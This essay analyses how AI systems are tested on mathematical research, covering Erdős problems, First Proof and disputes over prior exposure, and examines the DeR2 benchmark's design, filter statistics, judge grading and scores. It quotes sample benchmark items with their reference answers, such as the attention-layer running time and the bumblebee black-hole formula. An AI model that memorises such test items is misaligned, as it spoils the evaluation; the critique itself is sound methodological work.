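Grading is also harder when there is no known answer to compare against. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an attempt by Google DeepMind to solve Erdős problems, in which experts graded 200 of the candidate solutions and found only 6.5% "meaningfully correct". One remedy is to require a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

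*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on unsolved problems. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult from the 652 problems on his website that were still open. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

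A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. One of the five was a conjecture from 1931, which Astra disproved, about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. Erdős had called it perhaps his first serious problem.

These successes are good evidence against recall of a finished proof. Bloom, who follows the literature on these problems closely, listed them as open several months after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra also solved problem 74 on all six tries and problem 126 on all four, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each. A model recalling a stored proof would be more likely to produce the same argument every time. Future models may train on the new proofs, so their success on these problems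 would not be the same evidence against recall. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore suggest dropping any conjecture that someone solved before a model's cutoff.

AI has since settled much more famous questions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On December 2, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026), a Claude model proved that the answer is no by constructing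 a counterexample, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

The literature is very unlikely to contain an overlooked answer to problems this famous, because specialists had been looking for one for decades. Overlooked answers are a more realistic worry for lesser-known problems. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward variations on well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026.

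Estimating a model's success rate requires counting its failures as well as its successes. In early October 2026, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of the problems it attempted. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so outsiders have little evidence of where the ideas in the others came from. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead measures the success rate by testing models on a random sample of published conjectures.

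### A dispute over prior exposure

People can disagree about what information a system had, even when no solution has been published. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

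The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen this work, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before the announcement, and the company says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

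The proof is correct either way, but the two accounts differ on how much the agents had to discover. If Buckmaster is right, people at OpenAI may have known which method was promising and pointed the agents toward it, even if none of the work entered the training data. According to OpenAI, its own staff and agents developed the method by building on the published literature.

On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao (November 2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. The proof suggests that their approach was serious, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI knew in September. A literature search cannot settle that question because the disputed work was unpublished. The agents' full instructions and logs might show whether anyone had steered the agents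 toward the method, but would not show where that person got the idea.

### New answers from known methods

The second batch of First Proof includes an unusually clear case of a new answer that depended on an old one. A Möbius band is a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it intermittently for about four.

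For First Proof, Schwartz posed a variant in which the band consists of triangles that may stretch and shrink in certain ways. The published theorem does not cover such bands. A system would have to invent its own proof, or recognize that the 2025 paper was relevant and translate its argument. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to manage this fairly quickly, while someone who did not know it might need years.

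Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's argument. One followed the paper line by line in places, including its terminology and labels, without citing it. The systems could download papers during the test, so they may have retrieved the argument rather than recalled it. The translation still required reasoning, and one system added a construction that surprised the reviewers. But a grade of "correct" does not distinguish this translation, which was the graduate student's task, from the task that could take years.

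When the contributors tried the first batch of ten questions on two leading models, they received clearly correct answers to only two, and both were close to published work. Joe Kileel's question was a variation on a theorem in a 2024 paper he co-authored. The best answer came from a run whose prompt prohibited web search, and its proof differed from Kileel's. The paper may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found the approach independently.

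The other correct answer was better than the one Tamara Kolda, the contributor, had written. It included an idea she had missed, which seemed obvious in hindsight. Kolda then searched for related work and found the main idea in a 2016 preprint. Without that search, the answer would have looked like an original discovery.

Some solutions went beyond known approaches. For a second-batch problem about an equation with random noise, one system found a correct proof that differed from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. The contributors had spent four to five weeks on the problem and needed people with different specialties.

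*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof as a test of AI on "genuinely novel mathematics". The answers are novel, but the methods behind them range from new to almost copied. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao on "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" and treat it as a spectrum. At one end a model reproduces a known solution, and toward the other end it combines known results in ways that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. They add that experts may need considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a reworking of old ones.

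Failures on new questions are also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked a fact or failed to combine the facts it had. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model may also find a correct argument but be unable to express it in Lean, perhaps because Lean's library lacks a standard theorem the argument needs. Astra's 66 failures in the main test could include all three kinds, and the 3% score does not show how common each was.

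## A closed test built from recent theory papers

ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, and M-A-P, a nonprofit research community, built DeR2. The test compares a model's scores on four versions of each question to tell whether a model that fails a new question lacked a fact or reasoned badly.

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* identifies three faults in existing tests of document-based research. Many score whole search systems, and many let models answer from memory or guess a number that has an obvious form. They also often rely on the live web, where pages move or disappear, search engines update their indexes, and results differ by region, so two runs of the same test may give a model different evidence.

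DeR2 keeps the evidence constant by testing models in a closed sandbox, where each question has a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average, and the models have no web access. A less restrictive approach is to let agents search a stored copy of the web, as in a benchmark described by Epoch AI that uses a system called RetroSearch. The search stays fairly realistic, but a wrong answer can still come from either poor searching or poor reasoning. In DeR2, the model doesn't search and only has to find what it needs in the few documents provided.

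### From paper to question

The team recruited 81 annotators, all PhD students at universities in Project 985, a Chinese government program for leading universities. Each worked only in their own field and earned 2,500 yuan (roughly $350) per question.

An annotator starts with a theoretical paper from 2023 to 2025, dated by its preprint if it has one. The rules exclude physics and chemistry experiments, social surveys and numerical simulations, because nobody can derive a measured result from general principles alone. This makes the test cleaner but narrower, since it leaves out questions such as what a new compound did in the laboratory.

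The project page, ByteDance Seed and M-A-P's *DeR² Sandbox* (2026), lists the fields as physics, mathematics and IT. The three sample questions in the paper come from machine-learning theory, algebraic geometry and the physics of gravity. Neither the page nor the text of the paper gives the number of questions, so small differences between scores are hard to judge. For a score near 50%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points with 100 questions and about 5 with 400.

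Each item has five parts:

- The instruction is the question itself. It should address the paper's main research question, without being so broad that several answers would be valid or so narrow that the answer holds only inside that paper.
- The concepts are the gold concepts, meaning all the theorems, definitions and formulas needed for the solution and nothing else. Experimental values do not count.
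- The reasoning is a step-by-step solution that follows the paper's argument and uses every concept on the list.
- The answer is preferably a number, a formula or a brief conclusion. If it has to be long, the annotator adds a checklist for grading.
- The documents include some that contain the concepts and some distractors.

Annotators could use AI tools to brainstorm or summarize, but had to decide on the final question and answer themselves. The team had noticed that AI-written questions tended to go wrong by asking about a minor intermediate quantity that made sense only within the source paper, or by being so open that the official answer was one of many possible answers.

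### The difficulty filter

All the source papers are older than GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, so their dates do not rule out recall. The team relies mainly on a filter to exclude remembered answers.

The annotator tries each question on a model without web access, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528 or ByteDance's Doubao chatbot with its networking turned off. The model makes three attempts with the question alone and three with the gold concepts added. The question passes if:

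1. without the concepts, all three answers are wrong;
2. with the concepts, at least one answer is right and at least one is wrong.

The model's failures without the concepts suggest that it has not memorized the answer and cannot easily work it out. Getting both successes and failures with the list of concepts shows that the question can be solved from the list, but that the list does not simply give the answer away.

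Three attempts are not many, however. Suppose the model has a probability p of solving the question unaided and q of solving it with the concepts. If the attempts are independent, the probability of passing the filter is

(1 − p)³ × 3q(1 − q).

For p = 0.3, the first factor is 0.34, so about a third of the questions that the model can solve 30% of the time would pass the first rule. A reviewer later repeats the tests, which cuts this to about 12%. The second factor peaks at 0.75 when q = 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when q is 0.1 or 0.9. The filter therefore favors questions that the model gets right about half the time with the concepts and removes many that it could solve reliably. This selection partly explains a score well below 100% with the concepts.

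One model may be able to answer a question that another fails. In the main run, the 14 models averaged 55.9% when given only the question, so "unsolvable without the concepts" describes how a particular model performed in the filter rather than a property of the questions.

If the model succeeds on all three attempts with the concepts, the annotator can replace the concepts with the documents, including distractors, and test again. The annotator discards the question if the model again succeeds every time, and may keep it if the model fails at least twice. The rules do not cover a single failure. The team discourages this second test for sets of more than three PDFs, because common chat interfaces cannot hold that much text. Questions average 6.5 documents, so annotators probably could not use it often.

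The other remedy is to edit the item until it passes, by narrowing the question or by adding or removing concepts. This remedy also applies to questions that the model still answers every time when given the documents. The paper gives no remedy for questions that the model solves unaided or never solves when given the concepts.

Both remedies can affect the later comparison. The document test selects questions that are easy with the concepts and hard with the documents, which widens the gap between those two conditions. Removing a concept to make a question harder may leave the list incomplete, so that the model has to recall what is missing even when it is meant to have everything it needs. Repeated editing and testing also gives a question more chances to pass by luck.

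### Documents and review

Once a question passes, the annotator looks for documents, starting with the source paper's reference list. Each gold concept must appear in at least one related document, though one document can cover several concepts. The annotator then adds distractor documents on the same subject that contain none of the concepts. No document may state the answer or make it directly recoverable.

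The documents come from reference lists, so they can be much older than the source papers. One file for the gravity question is a 2018 paper. A model may therefore have been trained on some of the documents, even if its training data did not include the source paper's result.

Reviewers are annotators who have had at least three questions accepted, and they earn 350 yuan per item. They check that each question is self-contained and has a single clear answer, and that every concept is necessary and used in the reasoning. They also rerun the difficulty tests and search the documents again for leaked answers. Annotators and reviewers work together in a shared online workspace, which makes mistakes quick to fix but means the review is not fully independent.

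### The four evidence conditions

| Condition | What the model receives | What the condition should test |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-only | The question | Parametric knowledge |
| Concepts-only | The question and the gold concepts | Combining the right concepts in the right order |
| Related-only | The question and the related documents | Finding the concepts in documents, then combining them |
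| Full-set | The question, the related documents and the distractors | The same, while ignoring irrelevant material |

The conditions are useful only if testers report them separately. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) cites DeR2 as a test of tasks that depend on structured reasoning rather than factual recall. But the company's product page, *Seed2.0*, lists only one DeR2 score per model, without identifying the condition.

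### One question in four versions

One of the sample questions asks how long it takes to learn a multi-head attention layer. These layers are a central part of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A layer takes a sequence of k tokens, each represented by d numbers, and updates each token using information from the whole sequence. Several "heads" do this in parallel, and the layer adds up their results. With m heads, it computes

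F(X) = Σᵢ softmax(XΘᵢXᵀ) X Wᵢ, with i running from 1 to m.

X is the table of input numbers. For each head, the attention matrix Θᵢ determines how strongly each token draws on every other token. The softmax function turns these strengths into positive weights that add up to 1, and the projection matrix Wᵢ transforms the weighted average.

Now suppose a learner doesn't know the matrices and sees only random inputs of +1s and −1s, along with the layer's outputs. From these examples it must build a copy of the layer that gives nearly the same outputs for new inputs. The question is how the running time of "the proposed algorithm" depends on k, d, m and δ, the permitted probability of failure. The question specifies the required accuracy and excludes certain awkward special cases of the matrices.

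The expected answer is (kd)^O(m³) · log(1/δ), where O(m³) means at most a constant times m³. It appears to come from *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer* (Chen and Li, 2024), which proves that its algorithm runs in this time. The abstract states the main part of the formula, so a model with web access could copy most of the answer.

Given only the question, Claude Opus 4.1 answered (kd)^O(m) · log(1/δ), with m instead of m³ in the exponent. Ignoring constants, if kd is 100 and the layer has two heads, an exponent of m gives 100², or 10,000 steps, while m³ gives 100⁸, or 10 quadrillion. Claude had estimated the number of examples needed and multiplied it by the time needed to process each one. Its estimate of roughly (kd)^m examples agrees with Chen and Li's theorem, but Claude left out a long search that their algorithm performs after collecting the examples.

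However, the question does not identify "the proposed algorithm", and another algorithm could have a different running time. Chen and Li also proved that the worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the number of heads, but this does not rule out a method that takes only (kd)^O(m). A model therefore cannot get the expected answer by reasoning about the learning problem alone. It has to recall this result, reinvent this algorithm or guess, which makes the question too narrow under the annotators' own rules.

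Concepts-only removes most of this difficulty. The six gold concepts closely follow the six phases of Chen and Li's algorithm:

1. Estimate the sum of the projection matrices roughly, from the correlation between inputs and outputs.
2. Find inputs for which all the heads distribute their weights similarly, and use them to narrow down the region where the attention matrices can lie.
3. Use one point in that region as a stand-in for the attention matrices. It helps to find inputs for which every head puts nearly all its weight on one token, and these improve the estimate from step 1.
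4. Repeat step 2 with the better estimate.
5. Lay out a fine grid of candidate attention matrices. The grid covers only the m-dimensional space that the true matrices span, which is much smaller than the space of all possible matrices.
6. Try every combination of m candidates, fit the projection matrices to each, and keep the combination that best predicts some outputs held back for checking.

The model still has to work out the running time, which depends mainly on the search in step 6. For the required accuracy, the grid needs a spacing of about (kd)^(−m), ignoring constants in the exponent. This gives about (kd)^m points along each of the m dimensions, or (kd)^(m²) points in total. Choosing one of these points for each of the m heads gives (kd)^(m³) combinations. The concept list states that the remaining factor, log(1/δ), comes from the final check.

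This is a real derivation, but a short one compared with inventing the algorithm. Success in Concepts-only shows that a model can analyze a method described to it, which is useful in research, but not that it could have found the method.

In Related-only, the model receives papers instead of the list. Chen and Li's own paper cannot be among them, since its abstract would reveal the answer. The DeR2 team does not list the documents for this question, but the rules suggest they are earlier papers that Chen and Li cite. Chen and Li describe their algorithm as a significant departure from existing ones, so the earlier papers are more likely to contain its ingredients, such as ways to fit a linear model or search a grid, than its six steps. If so, the model has to invent part of the algorithm that Concepts-only provides. A lower score in Related-only would then reflect this extra work as well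 as any trouble extracting concepts from documents.

Full-set adds papers that don't help. Chen and Li cite many studies of what transformers can compute in principle, which are related to the topic but irrelevant to how long learning takes. Papers on learning simpler neural networks might be more distracting, because many of them use statistical methods that Claude mentioned in its wrong answer. Chen and Li explain why these methods seem unsuited to attention layers.

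### Running the test

The team ran each of the 14 models twice in every condition, with the same randomness settings, and averaged the two scores. In every prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and then give a final answer on the last line.

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* describes the input format as identical across conditions, but the prompts in its appendix differ in more than the information supplied. In Instruction-only and Concepts-only, the prompt contains everything the model needs to read. In the two document conditions, the model gets a tool for opening files. It first requests a list of file names, then opens one file per turn until it decides it has read enough. The prompt also includes instructions not to guess and to cite the files used. A model can therefore fail because it picks the wrong files or stops too early, and the added instructions may make it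 answer more cautiously than it would with the question alone.

Some models cannot take in the full set of documents, so the team's software shortens any text above 30,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 words. It keeps the first and last 15,000 characters and deletes the middle, where a theory paper often has its main derivations. Annotators checked that the related documents contained the concepts, but the paper doesn't mention repeating this check on the shortened texts.

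Gemini 3 Pro encountered one of these cuts in the gravity question, which asks for a formula describing a black hole in a modified version of Einstein's theory. It wrote that the derivation was missing from the file and used a formula from a later section instead. Its answer lacked a term for electric charge. The cut probably did not cause this error, because the 2018 paper deals with an uncharged black hole. The question's wording contributed to the error, since it mentions an external matter field without specifying that the field is electromagnetic.

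### How the judge model grades

A judge model, ByteDance's doubao-seed-1-6-251015, grades the answers. It sees the question, the correct answer, the model's answer, the gold concepts and the model's written reasoning, and it gives a single score between 0 and 1. The rubric describes five levels:

- 1: fully correct and complete, with clear reasoning that makes effective use of all the necessary concepts
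- 0.75: mostly correct, with minor omissions or skipped steps
- 0.5: the core idea is right, but there are noticeable errors or gaps
- 0.25: fundamentally wrong, with little valid content
- 0: completely wrong or irrelevant

The team calls the resulting percentages "answer-level accuracy" and describes an answer as correct if it matches the reference, allowing for rounding and equivalent formulas. But the rubric also allows partial credit, so a score of 50% could mean that half the answers were perfect or that every answer was half right. Claude's formula for the attention layer has the right general form and the right dependence on δ, so the judge could give it partial credit even though it doesn't match the reference.

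Showing the concepts to the judge may also favor conditions that give the model the same list. A model in Concepts-only is given the list and can easily mention every item. A model that reaches the right answer by another route, without the list, may lose points for not using the "necessary" concepts. This would make the concepts look more helpful than they are, though the effect may be small if the judge grades mainly on the final answer.

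The judge also appears to be Doubao-1.6-1015, one of the 14 models under test, and language models sometimes favor their own writing. The paper reports no comparison of the judge's scores with grades from human experts. The annotators had written a reference solution to every question, so they could have graded at least a sample of the answers.

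## What the differences between the four conditions measure

DeR2 scores each model in four conditions, and most of its conclusions come from subtracting one score from another. Let I, C, R and F be a model's scores in Instruction-only, Concepts-only, Related-only and Full-set.

- Knowledge loss, C − I, is the cost of having only the question and not the list of gold concepts.
- Extraction loss, C − R, is the cost of getting documents that contain the concepts instead of the list.
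- Distractor loss, R − F, is the cost of having distractor documents mixed in with the related ones.

The designers also report a "retrieval loss", which is the sum of the extraction and distractor losses:

C − F = (C − R) + (R − F).

The project page, *DeR² Sandbox*, uses "retrieval loss" to mean C − F in its results table but C − R in its list of gaps. C − F averages 24.2 points, and C − R averages 12.5. From here on, "retrieval loss" means C − F.

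### The scores

The table gives the scores of all 14 models in percent, with the extraction and distractor losses in points.

| Model | Instruction-only | Concepts-only | Related-only | Full-set | Extraction loss | Distractor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 | 13.5 | −1.2 |
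| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 57.0 | 14.5 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.6 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 49.3 | 14.0 | 12.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 55.9 | 74.4 | 65.0 | 52.7 | 9.4 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 78.5 | 66.6 | 51.5 | 11.9 | 15.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 57.7 | 43.2 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 41.8 | 9.5 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 45.2 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
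| Doubao 1.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 52.0 | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.2 | 69.8 | 62.1 | 50.2 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 50.6 | 70.8 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 | 20.4 | 12.0 |
| Average | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 | 12.5 | 11.7 |

On average, the list of concepts adds 19.5 points to the score for the question alone. The related documents contain the same concepts but add 7.0 points, about a third as much. When distractors are included with those documents, the average is 4.7 points lower than for the question alone.

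GPT-5.2 has a retrieval loss of 12.7 points and Gemini 3 Pro has one of 27.2, and almost all of the difference comes from distractors. The two models score within 3 points of each other when given the question alone and when also given the concepts, and their extraction losses are almost equal, at 12.4 and 12.6 points. Adding distractors lowers GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points but Gemini 3 Pro's by 14.6. This suggests that Gemini 3 Pro handles relevant papers about as well as GPT-5.2 but has trouble when irrelevant ones are mixed in, rather than being worse at using documents in general. A scientist using Gemini 3 Pro would have more reason to choose the papers carefully.

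General ability does not seem to explain this. Gemini 3 Flash, the smaller model in the same family, scores lower than Gemini 3 Pro in the other three conditions but 12.3 points higher in Full-set.

### When documents lower the score

Twelve of the 14 models did better with no documents than with the full set. The exceptions were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two models that distractors barely affected. The difference was between 7 and 12 points for seven of the twelve, and 3.2 points or less for the other five. The DeR2 paper reports no margins of error, so those five may be ties.

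The team's explanation is that models fail to switch from memory to evidence. A model that could have solved the problem from its own knowledge abandons that approach when given documents, then fails to build a sound argument from them. This may well happen, but the scores are only weak evidence for it. All 14 models scored higher with the related documents than with none, by 2.7 to 12.6 points, so models generally can switch to evidence and benefit overall when all the documents are relevant. The simplest reading of the scores is that distractors lead models to use the wrong material.

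Total scores also don't show how results change on individual questions. A model whose score falls by 5 points may have started failing 5% of the questions and solving no new ones, or started failing 25% and solving another 20%. The team's explanation would be more convincing if a model reliably solved many questions alone but reliably failed the same questions with documents.

### Later scores

The single DeR2 scores that ByteDance later published, without naming a condition, include 60.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 58.2% for its own Seed2.0 Pro. ByteDance Seed describes the test as one of extracting useful information from "noisy long-form technical documents", which sounds like Full-set. Four models that appear in both sets of results suggest otherwise:

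| Model | Later score | Full-set | Related-only | Average of the four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 53.7 | 68.3 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.0 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9 | 45.2 | 59.1 | 57.9 |

The later scores are close to the Related-only scores and almost as close to the four-condition averages. If they are Full-set scores, Gemini 3 Pro gained 12.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 13.7 on a rerun. Most of their distractor loss would then have come from the original set-up rather than the models.

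A single score isn't enough to calculate the gaps for Claude Opus 4.5 or Seed2.0 Pro. Neither set of results includes current leaders such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, whose gaps could be quite different.

### Over half right without evidence

DeR2 includes only questions that a model failed three times without help. Yet the 14 models scored between 49.3% and 65.8% when given only the question. If the models could already solve many of the questions, the test measures their use of new information less well than its designers intended.

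Bad luck in the filter accounts for some of this, because a model can fail three times on a question that it sometimes solves. Suppose that, before the test, every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of three failures is (1 − p)³, so the expected success rate on a fourth attempt is

∫ p(1 − p)³ dp / ∫ (1 − p)³ dp = (1/20) / (1/4) = 20%,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After six failures, counting a reviewer's repeat of the test, it is 1/8, or 12.5%.

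Bad luck can hardly explain an average of 55.9%. A model that answered a question correctly at that rate would fail it three times in a row only 8.6% of the time, and six times in a row 0.7% of the time. Annotators would have had to discard about 11 such questions for each one that passed even the first round.

Another possible cause is that annotators ran the filter on models such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, while the main run included stronger ones, several set to high reasoning effort. Stronger models should also do better with the concepts. The filter requires both successes and failures with the concepts, which implies an expected success rate of 50% under the same assumption. The observed average was higher, at 75.4%.

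This explanation is also incomplete, because Doubao 1.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 come from the same companies as the filter models and still scored 50.6% and 52.2%. All 14 models scored within 17 points of each other, which suggests that something raised all the scores.

Partial credit could have raised the scores above the success rates that annotators recorded. If a model got 30% of the questions fully right, 40% half right, 20% a quarter right and the rest wrong, its score would be 55%. An annotator who counted only fully correct answers would have recorded a success rate of 30%.

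The newer models may also have seen the source papers in training. For example, *Charged Spherically Symmetric and Slowly Rotating Charged Black Hole Solutions* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, July 2024) derives the answer to the black-hole question, and *Particle dynamics and optical appearance of charged spherically symmetric black holes* (June 2025) restates it. A model trained on either paper could recall the formula. Recall should raise the score on the question alone more than the score with the concepts. The scores do exceed the filter's predictions by more in Instruction-only (36 points) than in Concepts-only (25 points), but this is weak evidence because the Concepts-only score starts at 50% and has less room to rise.

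The team could find out how much each cause matters by running DeepSeek-R1-0528 through the main test and having experts grade its answers as right or wrong. If the experts scored it near 20% and the judge model scored it near 50%, that would suggest the grading is the cause. If both scored it near 20%, the other models would have to be stronger or have seen the papers.

A question that a model solves in every condition, for whatever reason, adds nothing to the gaps between conditions. If a model solves half the questions this way, an extraction loss of 12.5 points over the whole test means a loss of 25 points on the other half. The reported gaps may therefore understate how much trouble models have with material that is really new to them.

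### The charged black hole

The black-hole question illustrates several problems with the gaps. It concerns bumblebee gravity, which adds to general relativity a field that has a direction at every point and is nonzero even in empty space. This field breaks Lorentz symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics are the same in every direction and at every steady speed. The number ℓ measures how strongly the field breaks this symmetry.

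The question states that the bumblebee field points along the radius and that there is an "external coupled matter field". It asks for A(r), the part of the solution that describes how fast time passes at distance r from the center of a black hole. The expected answer is

A(r) = 1 − 2M/r + 2(1 + ℓ)q² / ((2 + ℓ)r²),

where M is the mass of the black hole and q its charge. Given the full set of documents, Gemini 3 Pro answered A(r) = 1 − 2M/r, which has no charge term.

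Liu and colleagues reached their formula in these steps:

1. They took the matter field to be an electromagnetic field that interacts directly with the bumblebee field, and picked a particular strength for this interaction.
2. They picked an energy function for the bumblebee field that contributes nothing to the equations, and set the cosmological constant, which represents the energy of empty space, to zero.
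3. The equations then showed that A(r) multiplied by S(r), the matching function for radial distances, is constant. They set this constant to 1 + ℓ, as in an earlier solution for an uncharged black hole.
4. The equations for the electromagnetic field gave an electric potential of q/r. They put this into the equations for gravity and solved for A(r).

The question does not identify the matter field, specify how strongly that field interacts with the bumblebee field, or state that the cosmological constant is zero. With a nonzero constant, Liu and colleagues get an A(r) with an extra term that grows as r². They also write the first solution in terms of the total conserved charge Q, which inverts the fraction, so the last term becomes (2 + ℓ)Q² / (2(1 + ℓ)r²). A model could correctly give this version, but a judge model comparing it with the reference might mark it wrong.

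The gold concepts supply most of what the question leaves out. They specify an electromagnetic field, describe its interaction with the bumblebee field and give the potential q/r. They therefore give the model information about which problem to solve, as well as how to solve it. The attention-layer question also leaves out information needed to identify the problem. For questions like these, the knowledge loss partly measures how vague the question is, and so does the extraction loss if the documents don't make clear which problem the annotator had in mind.

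Gemini relied on *An exact Schwarzschild-like solution in a bumblebee gravity model* (Casana, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2017), a preprint that appeared in a journal the next year. The paper solves the equations for empty space around an uncharged black hole. With the derivation cut from the file, Gemini correctly read A(r) from a later formula for the travel time of light.

The DeR2 team faults Gemini for ignoring the matter field. This criticism is fair because the question mentions a matter field and Gemini used a solution without one. A more careful model would still have had to guess the kind of field, but an electromagnetic field is a natural guess, and the related documents might have suggested it.

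It is also unclear whether a distractor caused this Full-set failure. Liu and colleagues took the form of the bumblebee field and the constant 1 + ℓ from Casana and colleagues. Both are gold concepts, so the paper that misled Gemini was probably one of the related documents. If Gemini happened to answer correctly in Related-only, this failure would still count toward distractor loss.

### Shortened files and the file tool

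The software cuts the middle out of long texts, so a paper of 60,000 characters loses half its content. Part of the extraction loss may therefore come from concepts the model never received.

The DeR2 team found that the concept list helped most on questions asking for a formula. They concluded that models given documents often fail to turn a described method into working steps. But shortening the documents could produce the same pattern, because it tends to remove derivations. To separate these explanations, the team could check which gold concepts remain in the shortened documents, then recalculate the extraction loss using only questions whose gold concepts all remain.

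The files are also in markdown, a plain-text format, and converting a paper to text can garble its formulas. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how models understand documents, varies the format separately, comparing extracted markdown, page images and original PDFs. DeR2 does not vary the format, so it cannot show how much the conversion matters.

The file tool also affects the extraction loss, because Concepts-only does not use it. It matters less for the distractor loss, since Related-only and Full-set use the same tool and prompt, but a longer list of files gives the model more chances to open the wrong ones or stop too early. GPT-5.2 may have had such a small distractor loss because it recognized the distractors by their file names, because it read everything and ignored what did not help, or because it kept opening files until it had the right ones. Researchers could tell which of these happened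 by checking logs of the files each model opened.

### Longer input

The concept lists in the published examples fit on a page, but the documents for an average question can run to 195,000 characters (very roughly 50,000 tokens) even after the cuts. If longer input makes models reason worse even when they find everything they need, the extraction and distractor losses both include an effect of length.

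In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting short problems into the necessary information and the question, then inserting filler text between them. The problems covered school arithmetic, general knowledge, programming and simple sums. In a separate run, they asked the model to repeat the information and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

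With essays as filler and inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B repeated 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions exactly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. Performance also fell when the filler was only spaces. In one example, the model was asked for x3, given that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. Without filler, it answered 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted, it repeated all the facts and worked out that x2 is 100, then wrote that it could not determine x3 because the value of x2 was missing.

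A similar drop occurred when the model could not attend to the filler, so that only the distance between the information and the question had changed. This is good evidence that length alone can hurt a model's performance, at least if the model is small.

The evidence for larger models is much weaker. Du and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Gemini model on the four kinds of task, with up to 30,000 spaces as filler. With 30,000 spaces, scores did not change in two of the 12 combinations of model and task, fell by between 1 and 7 points in eight, and rose by 6.2 points in one. In the last, Claude 3.5 on MMLU, the score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may have stopped giving answers in the required form. The table also has identical figures for Claude on simple sums and on programming, which looks like a copying error. The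 abstract's range of losses, 13.9% to 85%, therefore does not describe most of the results for the larger models.

A 5-point loss from length alone would be two-fifths of the average extraction loss in DeR2. But DeR2's problems are much harder than school arithmetic and may be more sensitive to length. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested a model 50 times on each of 30 olympiad-style mathematics problems, with and without long extra text. Accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard problems. The extra text also shortened models' reasoning. For Qwen3.5-27B, a few hundred tokens of it shortened the reasoning by 18% on average, and longer inputs shortened it by half.

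This suggests another explanation for the low Full-set scores. A model may start on a sound approach but stop too early, even if it never had to switch from memory to evidence. Comparing the lengths of the reasoning traces across the four conditions would be an easy first check.

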